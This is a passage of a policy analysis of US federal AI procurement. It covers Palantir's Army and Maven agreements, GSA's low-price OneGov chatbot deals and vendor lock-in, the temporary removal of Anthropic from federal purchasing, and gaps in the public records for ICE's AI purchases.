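The U.S. Army argued in its notice of intent that "Only Palantir can directly provide the full suite of their commercial solutions" with the necessary security approvals. The approvals are a real constraint, but almost any company is the only one that can directly provide all of its own products. The Army's argument about paperwork was better, because separate offices were negotiating, modifying and renewing contracts for the same software.

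Federal Compass' *CONSOLIDATED ENTERPRISE AGREEMENT FOR PALANTIR USG INC'S COMMERCIAL SOLUTIONS* shows obligations of $414.1 million, or 4% of the agreement's ceiling. Nearly all of this came from 20 orders between the end of July and the end of December 2025. One order on 21 November accounted for $252.5 million.

HigherGov's entries for three orders show how other offices join the agreement. One order was for evaluation licences for DISA's financial operations, and all the terms of the Army's contract apply to it. Another was for licences at the Washington Navy Yard, and a third was for redesigning the screens of the Army's Logistics Modernization Program. All three entries give the same sole-source reason, that only one company can provide the product or service. This is easy to accept for a Palantir licence but less so for the redesign, since other companies can redesign screens, though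 perhaps not on Palantir's platform.

The ceiling seems less surprising given the size of Palantir's existing business. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) put the company's defence revenue at $903 million in fiscal year 2025, which would total about $9 billion over ten years if it stayed at that level. But they found that this revenue had typically grown by 54% a year since 2016. If that growth continued and all the revenue came through this agreement, the Army would reach the ceiling within four years and have to decide whether to raise it.

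### Functions that arrive without a contract action

Maven began with computer vision, and the Maven Smart System now also offers tools based on large language models. In November 2024, six months after the Army awarded the contract, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude model to classified networks through its own AI platform, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Users can ask questions about documents they upload and work with interactive assistants. A former Maven technology chief said language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible responses.

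The Pentagon's public notices for the Maven contract mention a prototype in 2024 and software licences in 2025, but not language models. They don't show whether the Army negotiated for the language-model tools or received them with its licences. The change from spotting vehicles to suggesting what to do about them may matter more to a commander than a higher contract ceiling, but of the two, only the ceiling appears in the contract record.

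Users can add functions too. One Maven tool lets them build, test and release features based on language models without writing code. State's agreement with Palantir also includes tools that need little or no code. Even if a contracting officer carefully checked what the software did when the order was placed, the officer and the vendor might not know what it does a year later.

The scope test does little to control updates, because it applies to orders and modifications, and an update may involve neither. GSA's new clause requires vendors to report changes that make a language model noticeably worse, so it would not cover a new tool that works well. A security review can still catch some changes. Toh and Ayoub note that the Pentagon certified Claude for its classified systems. But that approval concerned use on protected networks and does not show that anyone tested the model's advice on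 targets.

### Whether growth means weak oversight

The figures alone don't show that officials stopped paying attention. Most of these ceilings are far above the money obligated, although State had used at least 69% of the medical bureau's ceiling by October 2025.

| Agreement or order | Value at the start | Later value | Obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven IDIQ contract | $480 million, May 2024 | $1.275 billion, May 2025 | $293–329 million |
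| Army agreement with Palantir | $10 billion, July 2025 | No change | $414 million |
| ICE case management order | About $17 million, 2022 | At least $96 million, October 2025 | Not given separately from the order's value |
| State medical bureau BPA | $99.6 million, September 2022 | No change | $69–80 million |
| State department-wide BPA | $410 million, September 2025 | No change | $32–35 million |

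An agreement may also grow because the software is useful. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, more than double the number in January. A senior Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began, and said that "everybody wants this" (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). CSIS cites an assessment of Army exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war.

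These are good reasons to buy more licences, but they are mostly evidence of speed and popularity, as is the Pentagon's figure of 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. Toh and Ayoub argue that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested and that commanders may defer too readily to its recommendations. They also report that the Pentagon has sharply cut its work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. Users can judge whether a system saves them time, but they are not well placed to count the people it misidentified.

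Consolidation can save money and improve oversight. The Army said its agreement removes the fees that resellers added and gives it volume discounts, although its announcement did not include a figure for the savings. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) interpreted the deal as an effort to streamline buying and noted that the Army had cancelled plans for another $10 billion software contract four months earlier. Before the consolidation, outsiders who wanted to total the Army's spending on Palantir had to find dozens of contracts, including some in which Palantir was a subcontractor. The orders now share one parent contract number. The consolidation also replaced many separate renewal decisions with one agreement that can run until 2035.

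The Army promised in capital letters that the agreement would not replace competition on any future programme, and a later award is some evidence that it meant this. In September 2026 it awarded a Palantir subsidiary $48.1 million to replace nine old ammunition-tracking systems. According to *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (Terrill, 2026), Palantir beat other vendors in a three-phase selection that took six weeks. The Army compared how well the vendors combined data from old systems, forecast needs and supported soldiers with poor connections. The case also weakens the argument that competition is too slow for software.

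A Pentagon memo from the previous month suggests the opposite. On 4 August the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, told officials to fund up to $243.9 million of Palantir services through March 2027. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026) reports that he did not specify the products or the source of the money. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) notes that the memo also did not mention the justifications that sole-source work requires. A Pentagon official called it a standard planning directive and said the department issued similar ones for other companies, but declined to give examples. The memo does not itself place an order, and officials may still write the justifications, but they would do so after their superior had chosen the vendor.

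Showing that nobody reviewed an expansion requires checking the agency's file and finding that the decision is missing. For a higher ceiling, the file would lack a written explanation of why the increase stayed within scope. For a new office's order, it would lack a stated need, and for a new function, it would lack a test or approval. GAO or an agency's inspector general could publish such a finding, and a protest can force the agency to hand over its records. The public records for these agreements contain no such finding. A missing public document is much weaker evidence, because agencies don't publish most of the file.

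ICE and State both published reasons, so an official at each agency had to defend the expansion in writing. The Army explained Maven's increase only by expected demand. In March 2026, however, Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, and the department's request for fiscal year 2027 includes more than $1.5 billion to expand access. Congress can question or refuse that request, which makes it a stronger check than a one-paragraph notice, but Congress still would not learn from it which functions had been added since 2024.

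In its notice of intent, the Army also promised to reassess the Palantir agreement every 18 to 24 months, so the first reassessment is due between the end of January and the end of July 2027. The notice does not commit the Army to publishing the result, but if the file contains no reassessment by August 2027, an auditor will be able to say that the Army skipped a promised review.

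## Low-price agreements and the cost of changing vendor

If the Army concludes in its first reassessment that another company's software would serve it better than Palantir's, switching would require it to move its data, retrain its staff and take the new product through security approval. A buyer is in vendor lock-in when the costs of switching are high enough to keep it with its present supplier.

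Governments had trouble changing vendors of databases and office software long before chatbots existed. But since August 2025, a federal department has been able to give every employee a leading chatbot for about a dollar, so it can come to depend on one vendor before anyone has compared the alternatives.

The cost of changing vendor also affects how much the current vendor can charge. Suppose the Benefits Office has 2,000 employees who have used one chatbot for a year, and each would need ten hours to become as good with another. At $60 an hour, changing would cost $1.2 million in staff time, on top of the new vendor's price. The current vendor could therefore charge up to $1.2 million more than an equally good rival, and the office would still save nothing by leaving.

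### What ties an agency to an AI vendor

Habit is probably the main thing tying agencies to a general chatbot. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, thinks the OneGov deals may not lock agencies into one product technically, but that "behavioral lock-in" has already arrived. She told a webinar that she would weep if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Employees may also keep using a tool after their agency withdraws it. In a Thomson Reuters study that FedScoop cites, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools their organization had not approved.

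A flat price speeds this up. GSA's *Buy SI* guide (SI stands for "super intelligence", the guide's term for AI) recommends that agencies start with a small group of users and measure the results. But at $1 per agency, 50,000 users cost the same as 50, so a department saves no money by starting small.

Prompts, the written instructions that people give a model, also make it harder to change vendor. Staff spend months finding wording that works with one model, and another model may respond to it differently. Once an office has built prompts into a routine, such as summarizing each new disability claim, it has to test the routine again before it can change models. The $1 offer for Claude included technical help with building the product into agencies' work, which is useful but gives an agency more to rebuild if it leaves.

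An office can fairly easily replace a chatbot that only answers typed questions. If the chatbot can also search case files, replacing it means rebuilding its links to the agency's data and the rules about who may see which file. Under an existing agreement, an agency can add such links through a series of small orders, none of which looks like a decision to depend on the vendor. The State Department's argument for continued access to Palantir's platform shows how dependent an agency can become.

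Data rights determine what an agency can take with it when it changes vendor, and FEMA lacked them for its damage model. In a 2025 memorandum, OMB told agencies to seek contract terms that protect against lock-in, but the first $1 deals came 14 months before GSA's AI clause took effect.

Security approval favours vendors that already have it. GSA requires cloud services to have FedRAMP authorization or be in the process of getting it, and each agency must also accept the risk by signing an authority to operate. To save money, GSA advises agencies to build on authorities that other agencies have already signed. This is sensible, but it usually makes the vendor with the most federal customers the quickest to approve at the next agency.

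### The first offers

GSA announced its deal for ChatGPT in August 2025 and the one for Claude a week later, as MeriTalk reported. GSA described the Claude offer as up to a year of Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government for $1 per agency. The offer was open to Congress and the courts as well as executive agencies, and users would get new models as Anthropic released them. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. xAI offered its product for 42 cents and Perplexity for 25 cents, while Microsoft offered its Copilot assistant free for the first year.

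The published price of Claude later changed. By August 2026, *OneGov IT*, GSA's list of current discounts, gave it as $1 per user. At that price, a department with 50,000 users would pay $50,000 instead of $1, exceeding the $15,000 limit below which officials can buy without comparing vendors.

In May 2026 a GSA official said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people. That figure counts everyone with access, so it doesn't show how many people used the products. OpenAI said it had more than a million users across federal, state and local government.

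GSA argued that the offers let agencies try the technology before starting a long acquisition. Tillipman pointed out that the FAR warns against prices below cost, because a vendor can win business with a low price and recover its losses once the customer depends on it. In a March 2026 paper, she called the year of low prices "the moment to secure terms and build the capacity to walk away".

### Removing and restoring Anthropic

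An unplanned test of that capacity had begun in late February. In negotiations over the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February the president used social media to order agencies to "CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", and the defence secretary called the company a supply chain risk, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

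GSA then removed Anthropic from the Schedule and from USAi. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported that the Treasury, State and HHS had confirmed they were complying with the order. As of April, according to Wiley, the government had not yet issued a formal exclusion order or government-wide instructions for carrying out the president's post.

GSA could therefore close the main ordering route for every agency without any agency deciding anything about its own contract. If each agency had bought Claude separately, each would have had to cancel its own contract and could have been asked why. The president's order covered all agencies, so most would probably have stopped using it anyway, but GSA's control made the removal faster and more complete.

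It also made the reversal fast. On 26 March a federal court in California blocked enforcement of the president's and the secretary's directives, effective 2 April. GSA restored Anthropic the next day, so agencies could order from the Schedule again without negotiating new contracts. Anthropic's lawsuit, rather than any of the ordinary purchasing checks, ended the removal after about five weeks.

In August the California court ruled for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* attributes that decision to a broad reading of the law and predicts that contractors will be more careful about publicizing disputes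 with the department.

Civilian agencies meanwhile resumed buying Claude. The Federal Communications Commission ordered it through Carahsoft in May and July, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The Department of Energy's top technology official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" it. Even the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon called the company a risk.

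### How HHS and the FDA switched

HHS made Claude available to its whole workforce in December 2025, a couple of months after ChatGPT, as FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* reported. The president's post gave agencies six months to phase Claude out, but HHS took one weekend. On Monday 2 March, its technology office emailed employees that they could no longer log in and should move their work to the department's other approved tools. ChatGPT and Gemini remained available, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*.

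The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, moved more gradually. It had its own AI platform, Elsa, through which staff could use several models, including Claude. Staff learned from a banner on an internal website that Gemini was already in Elsa and would become the main model. For a while they had both, so they could try Gemini before losing Claude.

Elsa is good evidence against strong claims about vendor lock-in. The agency owned the platform and had more than one supplier for it, so it could change the main model without giving everyone new software. Similarly, HHS could cut off Claude in a weekend because it had already bought two substitutes for almost nothing.

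An FDA employee was less positive, telling NOTUS that losing Claude would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". Reviewers there had spent a year learning to write prompts. The employee thought nothing could replace Claude for scientific reviews, regulatory writing or statistical programming, and doubted that Gemini could do the work. This was one anonymous employee's forecast, made within days of the order. A comparison of reviewers' work before and after the change would be better evidence.

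The employee's two complaints also describe different problems. If Claude is simply better at analysing studies, the FDA has lost a good product, and its preference for that product is not evidence of lock-in. The lost training is a switching cost, which reviewers would have faced even if Gemini had been just as good.

The episode doesn't show how much a permanent change would cost, because the Schedule's ban on Claude lasted five weeks and HHS returned to the product before October.

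### The offers expire

The deals for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were due to end on 30 September 2026. A few weeks earlier, agencies still had little idea what they would pay afterwards. According to Carahsoft's page for Gemini, customers had to renew at a price per user, but the page did not list that price. According to its page for ChatGPT, subscriptions would not renew automatically and the price would depend on the number of users.

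OpenAI was the first company to reach an agreement, which GSA (2026) announced on 10 September. It gives agencies 27 months of usage at half price, with no minimum order, access fee or spending commitment. State, local and tribal governments can use it too. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that OpenAI also waived its monthly fee of $15 per user.

Will (2026) reports in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that the extension kept the old price and that Anthropic then agreed to a similar deal with a 40% discount. The discount also applies when agencies buy directly from Anthropic, which plans to extend it to purchases through cloud providers.

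Google has twice extended its 47-cent offer. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported that the first extension ran out on Sunday 15 November and that GSA's website showed the new date the following Tuesday.

| Product | First price | What replaced or extended it | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage from 1 October 2026 | December 2028 |
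| Claude | $1 per agency, later listed as per user | Extended to 31 October, then 40% off usage | January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Extended to 15 November, then again | February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per organization | Original offer still running | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Original offer still running | March 2027 |

Vendors bill for usage by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The analyst firm Gartner warns that token bills are hard to predict because vendors don't make clear how they calculate them. Forrester, another analyst firm, warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports both warnings.

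A small share of users could account for most of an agency's bill. At the Benefits Office, for example, 1,900 of the 2,000 employees each use $10 of tokens a month after the discount, or $228,000 a year in total. The other 100 each run automated tasks that cost $250 a month, which adds $300,000 a year. That 5% of employees accounts for 57% of the $528,000 annual bill. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports, and an office with users like these would need to do both.

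A bill of that size is also above the $350,000 threshold, so the competition rules, which did not cover the $1 order, would now apply. But the office would hold its first real competition for the chatbot only after 2,000 people had spent a year getting used to one of the products. This is the clearest way in which a nominal price weakens a check, because the incumbent would start with an advantage that the office gave it without a competition.

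Because the new deals have no minimum spend, an agency can stop using ChatGPT or Claude at any time without owing either company anything more. The deals protect agencies less well against price rises, because the discount is a percentage of a list price the vendor sets. If OpenAI doubled its list price, an agency with a 50% discount would pay the old full price.

Bot Mutiny's blog post *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) reports that GSA's summary of the ChatGPT deal includes some safeguards, namely most-favoured pricing, a one-year checkpoint and a requirement that OpenAI give GSA data on usage and savings. Most-favoured pricing normally entitles a buyer to a price as good as other customers get, so it wouldn't stop a rise that applied to everyone. The data could help GSA negotiate the next renewal. In December 2025, Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had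 hoped for a more open arrangement in which vendors would show agencies how much they used and what it cost to serve them.

Tillipman had predicted that the government's leverage would "not survive renewal". So far, she has been only partly right. Agencies now pay for what they used to get almost free, and they pay more as they use more. But GSA obtained large discounts without promising to spend anything, and Google's decision to keep charging 47 cents suggests that vendors are still competing for federal users.

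### The HHS notice

HHS prepared for the end of the $1 price differently. On 19 October, 12 days before the Claude offer expired, it gave notice that it intended to make a sole-source award to Anthropic. The limited award would keep the service running until HHS could hold a competition for a multiple-award BPA covering advanced AI models. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) quotes the notice's main reason: "the requirement is continuity of the existing Claude deployment".

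HHS said it needed chat, drafting, summarization, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls, and argued that only Claude could provide them. This seems inconsistent with its instruction to staff in March to move their work to other approved tools. ChatGPT and Gemini can both chat, draft and summarize. The argument works only if HHS requires that it keep using Claude, a requirement no other company could ever meet.

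Tillipman thought HHS seemed to admit in the notice that it depended on Claude. She found the sole-source claim questionable because the department had described fairly general chatbot services. If changing vendor was too costly, she thought, HHS had negotiated badly despite the warnings. She said reluctance to go through a difficult change was "not a normal justification".

HHS may still have had a reasonable practical case. It had taken Claude away from its staff once that year, and a second interruption, then a third change after the competition, could have cost more than a short extension. To make this argument openly, a department would have to estimate its switching costs, and it could use that estimate when negotiating the next price.

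The $1 deal also made it harder to write an honest justification, because the exception for logical follow-on work depends on an earlier competition. If HHS got Claude through the $1 offer, as the timing suggests, there was probably no such competition. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions about the notice, so it isn't certain that the award would continue that deal.

Eight days after the notice, GSA announced the 40% discount. HHS could now keep Claude running through the Schedule and pay only for what it used, so it no longer risked a break in service when the old offer expired. It would still have to justify a large order to one vendor, but it could no longer rely so heavily on the deadline to do so. HHS does not appear to have since announced a signed award or a date for the BPA competition.

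The planned BPA is the most promising part of the notice because, if several companies win places, HHS offices can compare models each time they order. Until then, the interim award strengthens the incumbent's position, as each month staff accumulate more prompts and projects that they would have to move to a new vendor.

### Keeping several vendors

The best argument for OneGov is that it offers competing products on similar terms. An agency could have bought all five chatbots in the table for less than $4 in their first year. Buying several removes much of any one vendor's power over price, as long as staff use more than one. HHS had three by the end of 2025, and its experience in March shows the benefit.

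Using several vendors has drawbacks too. Security staff must approve each product, trainers must teach each one, and employees may still settle on a favourite. The deals now end on different dates, from February 2027 to January 2029, which will make it hard for agencies to compare all five vendors on equal terms. The two replacement deals also work differently from the other three. An agency that wants to test Gemini against Claude today would pay 47 cents a year for Gemini and by the token for Claude.

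A shared platform such as Elsa or USAi removes some of the difficulty of changing vendor by offering several models through one interface. Staff keep the same login and files when the agency changes the model, although they may still have to rewrite their prompts. GSA now charges agencies a platform fee for USAi and passes on the cost of the models they use. An agency comparing USAi with a vendor's own chatbot should take into account that the fee also pays for an easier way to change models. But agencies using USAi still depend on GSA's decisions about which models to keep, as the removal of Anthropic showed.

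### What the savings claims rest on

GSA says OneGov has saved the government about $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI agreements covering roughly 3.5 million employees. That is about $400 for each employee with access, more than twice the annual total of the $15 monthly fee that OpenAI waived. GSA does not explain in its announcement how it calculated the savings.

How much agencies saved depends on what they would have bought otherwise. If GSA multiplied normal licence prices by the number of people given access, it counted savings on many licences that no agency would have paid for. GSA's own preference for paying by use on USAi suggests that agencies would not have bought so many. Agencies that were already paying for AI, such as the Department of Energy, which first bought Claude in 2024, probably did save money.

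Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates that the new Claude deal will save $1 billion. If all of that comes from the 40% discount, governments would use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at list prices and pay $1.5 billion. State and local buyers would account for some of this, and Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate. Still, a product that federal agencies got for $1 could become one of the government's larger AI expenses within about two years.

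Anthropic reports that weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February, despite the five weeks off the Schedule. Usage across civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. This growth may show that the product is valuable, but it also means more people would have to switch products if an agency changed vendor.

### How concentrated the market is

The broadest data on AI vendors come from Dawson, Denford and Desouza, three academics who have tracked federal AI contracts since 2022. They publish their analysis with the Brookings Institution, most recently in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026). Their summary for IBM, *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026), reports that obligations rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026, and that the potential value of the contracts rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion.

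Large, established firms, including Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, dominate by total contract value, while 87% of vendors hold only one or two contracts. Dawson and colleagues see this as healthy, because small firms can still enter and experiment while large ones deliver big projects. That is plausible, but a small contract gives a new company little protection if an agency later moves the work into one large agreement, as the Army did with Palantir. Dawson and colleagues also worry that only one AI contract went to a small business owned by a woman.

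These figures mostly measure ceilings, since agencies had obligated only about 8% of the potential value. The Department of Defense accounted for 98.9% of the potential value, which leaves about $1.1 billion for all civilian agencies combined. The State Department's agreement with Palantir has a ceiling of $410 million, and DHS's has a ceiling of $1 billion. Together they exceed the civilian total, so the data must predate or leave out at least one of them.

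Contract values are also a poor measure of how much agencies depend on chatbots. The orders that gave 3.4 million people access to AI cost $1 or less per agency, so they would barely show up in a table of spending, though they may have changed more working habits than many large contracts. Measuring that dependence would require knowing how many people use each product, how many prompts and data connections an agency would have to rebuild to change vendor, and whether it has a second product ready.

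Federal contracting is becoming more concentrated outside AI as well. Across all federal purchasing, the number of contractors fell 3% in fiscal year 2025, and most of the loss was among firms with under $50 million a year in federal contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractor Giants Dominate, Tier of Small Firms Shrinks* (2026). Those smaller firms' combined revenue from federal contracts fell 6%, to $124 billion.

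Renewing a framework agreement may not bring in new suppliers either. In February 2026 GSA named the first 43 companies on Alliant 3, a large government-wide technology contract on which it expects to award 76 places. Bloomberg Government's *Legacy IT Vendors Command Spots on New GSA Alliant 3 Contract* (2026) found that 23 of the 43 had received 92.5% of spending on the previous contract since fiscal year 2018. Those 23 may have won their places on merit, since they had years of relevant work to show. The other 20 can now compete for orders, and how much of the work they win will be a better test of lock-in than the list of names.

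## What the public and Congress can see, and what reports would add

Anyone who wants to know what agencies spend on AI must use records that agencies publish for other reasons. Purchasing offices enter contract data, technology offices list AI uses, and privacy offices assess databases of personal information. These records are poorly connected, as one large order shows.

On 30 April 2026, ICE placed a one-year, $86.3 million order with Palantir under DHS's $1 billion blanket purchase agreement. That order made up 82% of what DHS had obligated under the agreement by late May.

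### Following one order through the records

The first record is the entry for the agreement in FPDS, the government's contract database. DHS described the purpose in one sentence that did not mention AI. The entry form has a box for the ordering procedure, which officials may leave blank if they give a web address instead. DHS left it blank and gave the address of FPDS.

The second record is the entry for the order, which HigherGov (2026) reproduces. ICE wrote that the order provides "modernization and operational capability" for its "enforcement case management system". The form allows 250 characters for this description. ICE used 245 but did not name a product, a function or AI. Voidly (2026), which copies records from the government's spending website, USAspending, shows the same sentence with the order's amount and dates.

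ICE may be using this order to pay for ImmigrationOS, its system for choosing whom to arrest, since the order names Enforcement and Removal Operations, the branch that wanted the system. The entry does not confirm this. The State Department described its own Palantir agreement in far more detail. That description, in HigherGov, mentions "proprietary ai/ml features" and the security level. It is much longer than 250 characters, so the limit does not seem to be firm.

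DHS posted its reasons for choosing Palantir on 14 May, two weeks after ICE placed the order and nine days after the work began. Govly's summary describes a system for investigative case management, but the order is for the branch that carries out deportations. The notice also has its own number, FY25-00257. Cleat's *Limited Sources Justification DHS Wide Palantir Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2026) lists the attached document as FY20-00257, probably a typing error. By contrast, ICE's 2025 ImmigrationOS notice gave the contract, order and modification numbers, so a reader can match the reasons to the spending.

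DHS also publishes an inventory of its AI use cases. According to FedScoop, Palantir first appeared there in January 2026, as the vendor of a tool called ELITE. DHS explains in the tool's entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, that language models extract addresses from records such as warrants and that officers use the results as leads. DHS at first presumed that ELITE was high-impact AI, but then decided it was not, because officers check the addresses and base their decisions on the whole investigation.

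404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which draws on internal ICE material, describes more than the DHS inventory entry does. The tool fills a map with potential deportation targets, brings up a dossier on each person and scores how reliable the person's address is. Both accounts can be accurate if only the address extraction uses AI and DHS limited its entry to that part, but someone who read only the inventory would not learn about the map. Even if AI only extracts addresses, an error might not be minor for a family living at a misread address.

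DHS gives no contract number or price for ELITE. ICE began using it in June 2025, eight months before DHS signed the agreement, so it must have paid for the tool some other way at first. An outsider can't tell whether the $86.3 million order pays for it now.

| Record | Its own number | Other records whose numbers it gives |
|---|---|---|
| DHS agreement with Palantir | 70RTAC26A00000001 | Schedule contract, request for quotes |
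| ICE order | 70CTD026FC0000012 | Agreement, Schedule contract |
| Spending record | The order's number | Agreement |
| Justification notice | FY25-00257 | None in Govly's or Cleat's copies |
| ELITE inventory entry | DHS-2578 | None |

The last record is the privacy assessment. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to assess the privacy effects of technology that handles identifiable personal information before developing or buying it, and to publish the assessment where practicable. DHS acknowledges in the ELITE entry that the tool involves personal data but doesn't link to an assessment. It lists one source of the data, ICE's Enforcement Integrated Database, which ICE first assessed in 2010. An assessment of a database doesn't necessarily cover a language model later used to read it.

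GAO's auditors had a similar problem when they chose AI purchases to review. They started with the public inventories and news reports, then had to ask officials which entries involved a contract. One recent system that an agency suggested was not in the public inventory.

### Resellers and defence agencies

The ICE order is relatively easy to find because Palantir sells directly to the government. In May 2026 ICE also ordered licences for Babel Street's software, which searches online and location data, in a deal worth up to $56.9 million over five years. USAspending (2026) lists the recipient as Flywheel Data, a small Virginia company, and the parent contract belongs to NASA. A search for Babel Street by recipient would miss the order, because the name appears only in the description that an official typed. Many more products will reach agencies through resellers, since DHS's Carahsoft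 agreement alone covers more than 70 manufacturers.

Defence descriptions can be even shorter. The Navy described an order worth up to $64.6 million, listed by HigherGov, as "Operational Level - Palantir Licenses". Another USAspending record, copied by Voidly (2026), shows that the Army obligated $270.1 million in March 2026 for a "CDAO MSS task order". CDAO is the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and MSS presumably stands for Maven Smart System. The Army placed this order under its $10 billion general agreement with Palantir, so anyone comparing spending on Maven with the ceiling of the separate Maven contract would leave out the $270.1 million.

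The Department of Defense does not have to publish an AI use case inventory, and OMB's rules exempt the intelligence agencies too. GAO's auditors chose the four military purchases they reviewed from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Agencies do not have to enter a contract in the public database if the entry would reveal classified information, and unclassified defence entries appear only after a 90-day delay. Outsiders sometimes learn more from a dispute, as they did when Percipient.ai sued and described how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had tested its software.

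### How reliable the inventory is

Law enforcement was the most common use of AI in DHS's 2025 inventory, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The inventory therefore matters most to people who may be arrested, detained or refused entry, and some of the entries that concern them have changed without explanation.

OMB required agencies to have safeguards for high-impact AI in place by 3 April 2026 or stop using it. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS updated its inventory only in July. Customs and Border Protection had lowered the rating of an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had deleted its description of the tool's safeguards. ICE reclassified its licence plate reader as a pilot, although it had been in operation since September 2025, and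 removed the safeguard fields, which had all been marked "in-progress".

DHS also revealed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, though in January DHS had listed the tool as not yet deployed. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology considered the new entry a model of good disclosure because it names the vendor, the risks and the safeguards. But he noted that ICE had used the tool for a year before DHS told the public.

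Ratings depend on officials' judgement even when nothing changes. In *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, DHS rates a language model as "not high-impact". The model summarizes tips from the public and helps staff find urgent ones sooner. The Benefits Office's software does much the same with disability claims. By DHS's reasoning, the office might also rate it "not high-impact", as long as a person eventually read every claim.

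### Lessons that agencies didn't record

Some information about AI purchases is missing because agencies did not record it. GAO reported in April 2026 that the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. OMB had told agencies to share what they learned through a repository run by GSA, but none of the four had a policy that required officials to record it.

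In January 2023, the Department of Veterans Affairs retired its system for finding signs of suicidal thinking because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. Officials recorded no lessons that could have informed the department's several other AI purchases for suicide prevention.

All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to require such records, and DHS planned to update its purchasing guidance by July 2026. Such commitments can take years to carry out. In 2022 the Pentagon asked its staff for a toolkit of standard AI clauses and evaluation criteria, and they were still working on it in September 2025. Even if all four agencies follow through, the public may never see the lessons, which GAO asked them to share with other agencies.

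Inspectors general, who audit agencies from the inside, can find things that contract records don't contain. Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition and moves*, describes an August 2026 inspector general report on RAVEn, an analytics platform that ICE's investigators built for more than $150 million. Agents in six of the 11 field offices examined had largely stopped using it, and ICE had begun to shut it down. Complete spending data would have shown the $150 million but not the drop in use.

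Tang also reports on US visa screening, where the inspector general found in 2022 that 13 of 120 sampled case files did not adequately support the analysts' conclusions, partly because data transfers had failed. All three resulting recommendations were still open in October 2026, when ICE announced that it would move the screening system to Palantir's Foundry platform and cancelled a planned competition for the contract to support the old one.

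ICE published a five-page justification that gave no price, schedule or reason for choosing Palantir. It may have written the document only to support the $1.65 million award that keeps the old system running in the meantime. In that case, ICE did not have to explain the larger decision, and a rule on publishing justifications would not make it do so.

### AI labels and running totals

The simplest new duty would be to state on every order whether the product includes AI. That would have shown whether the ICE order included AI, which its 245-character description left unclear. The requirement would have to cover small orders, because large systems can start with them. In October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), US Citizenship and Immigration Services began paying Palantir less than $100,000 for "Phase 0" of a platform to vet marriages, under a contract that gave little detail about what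 the platform would do.

Officials could apply the label only to AI that they know about, and GSA's maintenance software came with a chatbot that nobody had requested. Vendors can also add AI in a later update, without a new order. As more software includes some AI, a yes-or-no label will distinguish fewer products. It would be more useful to record who makes the software, whether or not the maker is the recipient, and whether the AI's output concerns individual people.

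A running total would show how much of an agreement's ceiling an agency had used. Outsiders now depend on private sites such as HigherGov (2026), whose pages give two different totals for some agreements. The government already holds the order data and could publish one official figure at little cost. As the Army's $270 million Maven order shows, a total for each agreement would still divide one system's cost between two agreements, so Congress would also need totals for each system.

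Britain has a stronger rule for changes in value. Under its Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, public bodies must generally publish a notice before making a significant change to a contract. They may skip the notice if the value of a goods or services contract changes by 10% or less. If the Benefits Office's department were British, it would have to announce the rise in its ceiling from $50 million to $130 million before signing the change.

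### Faster publication

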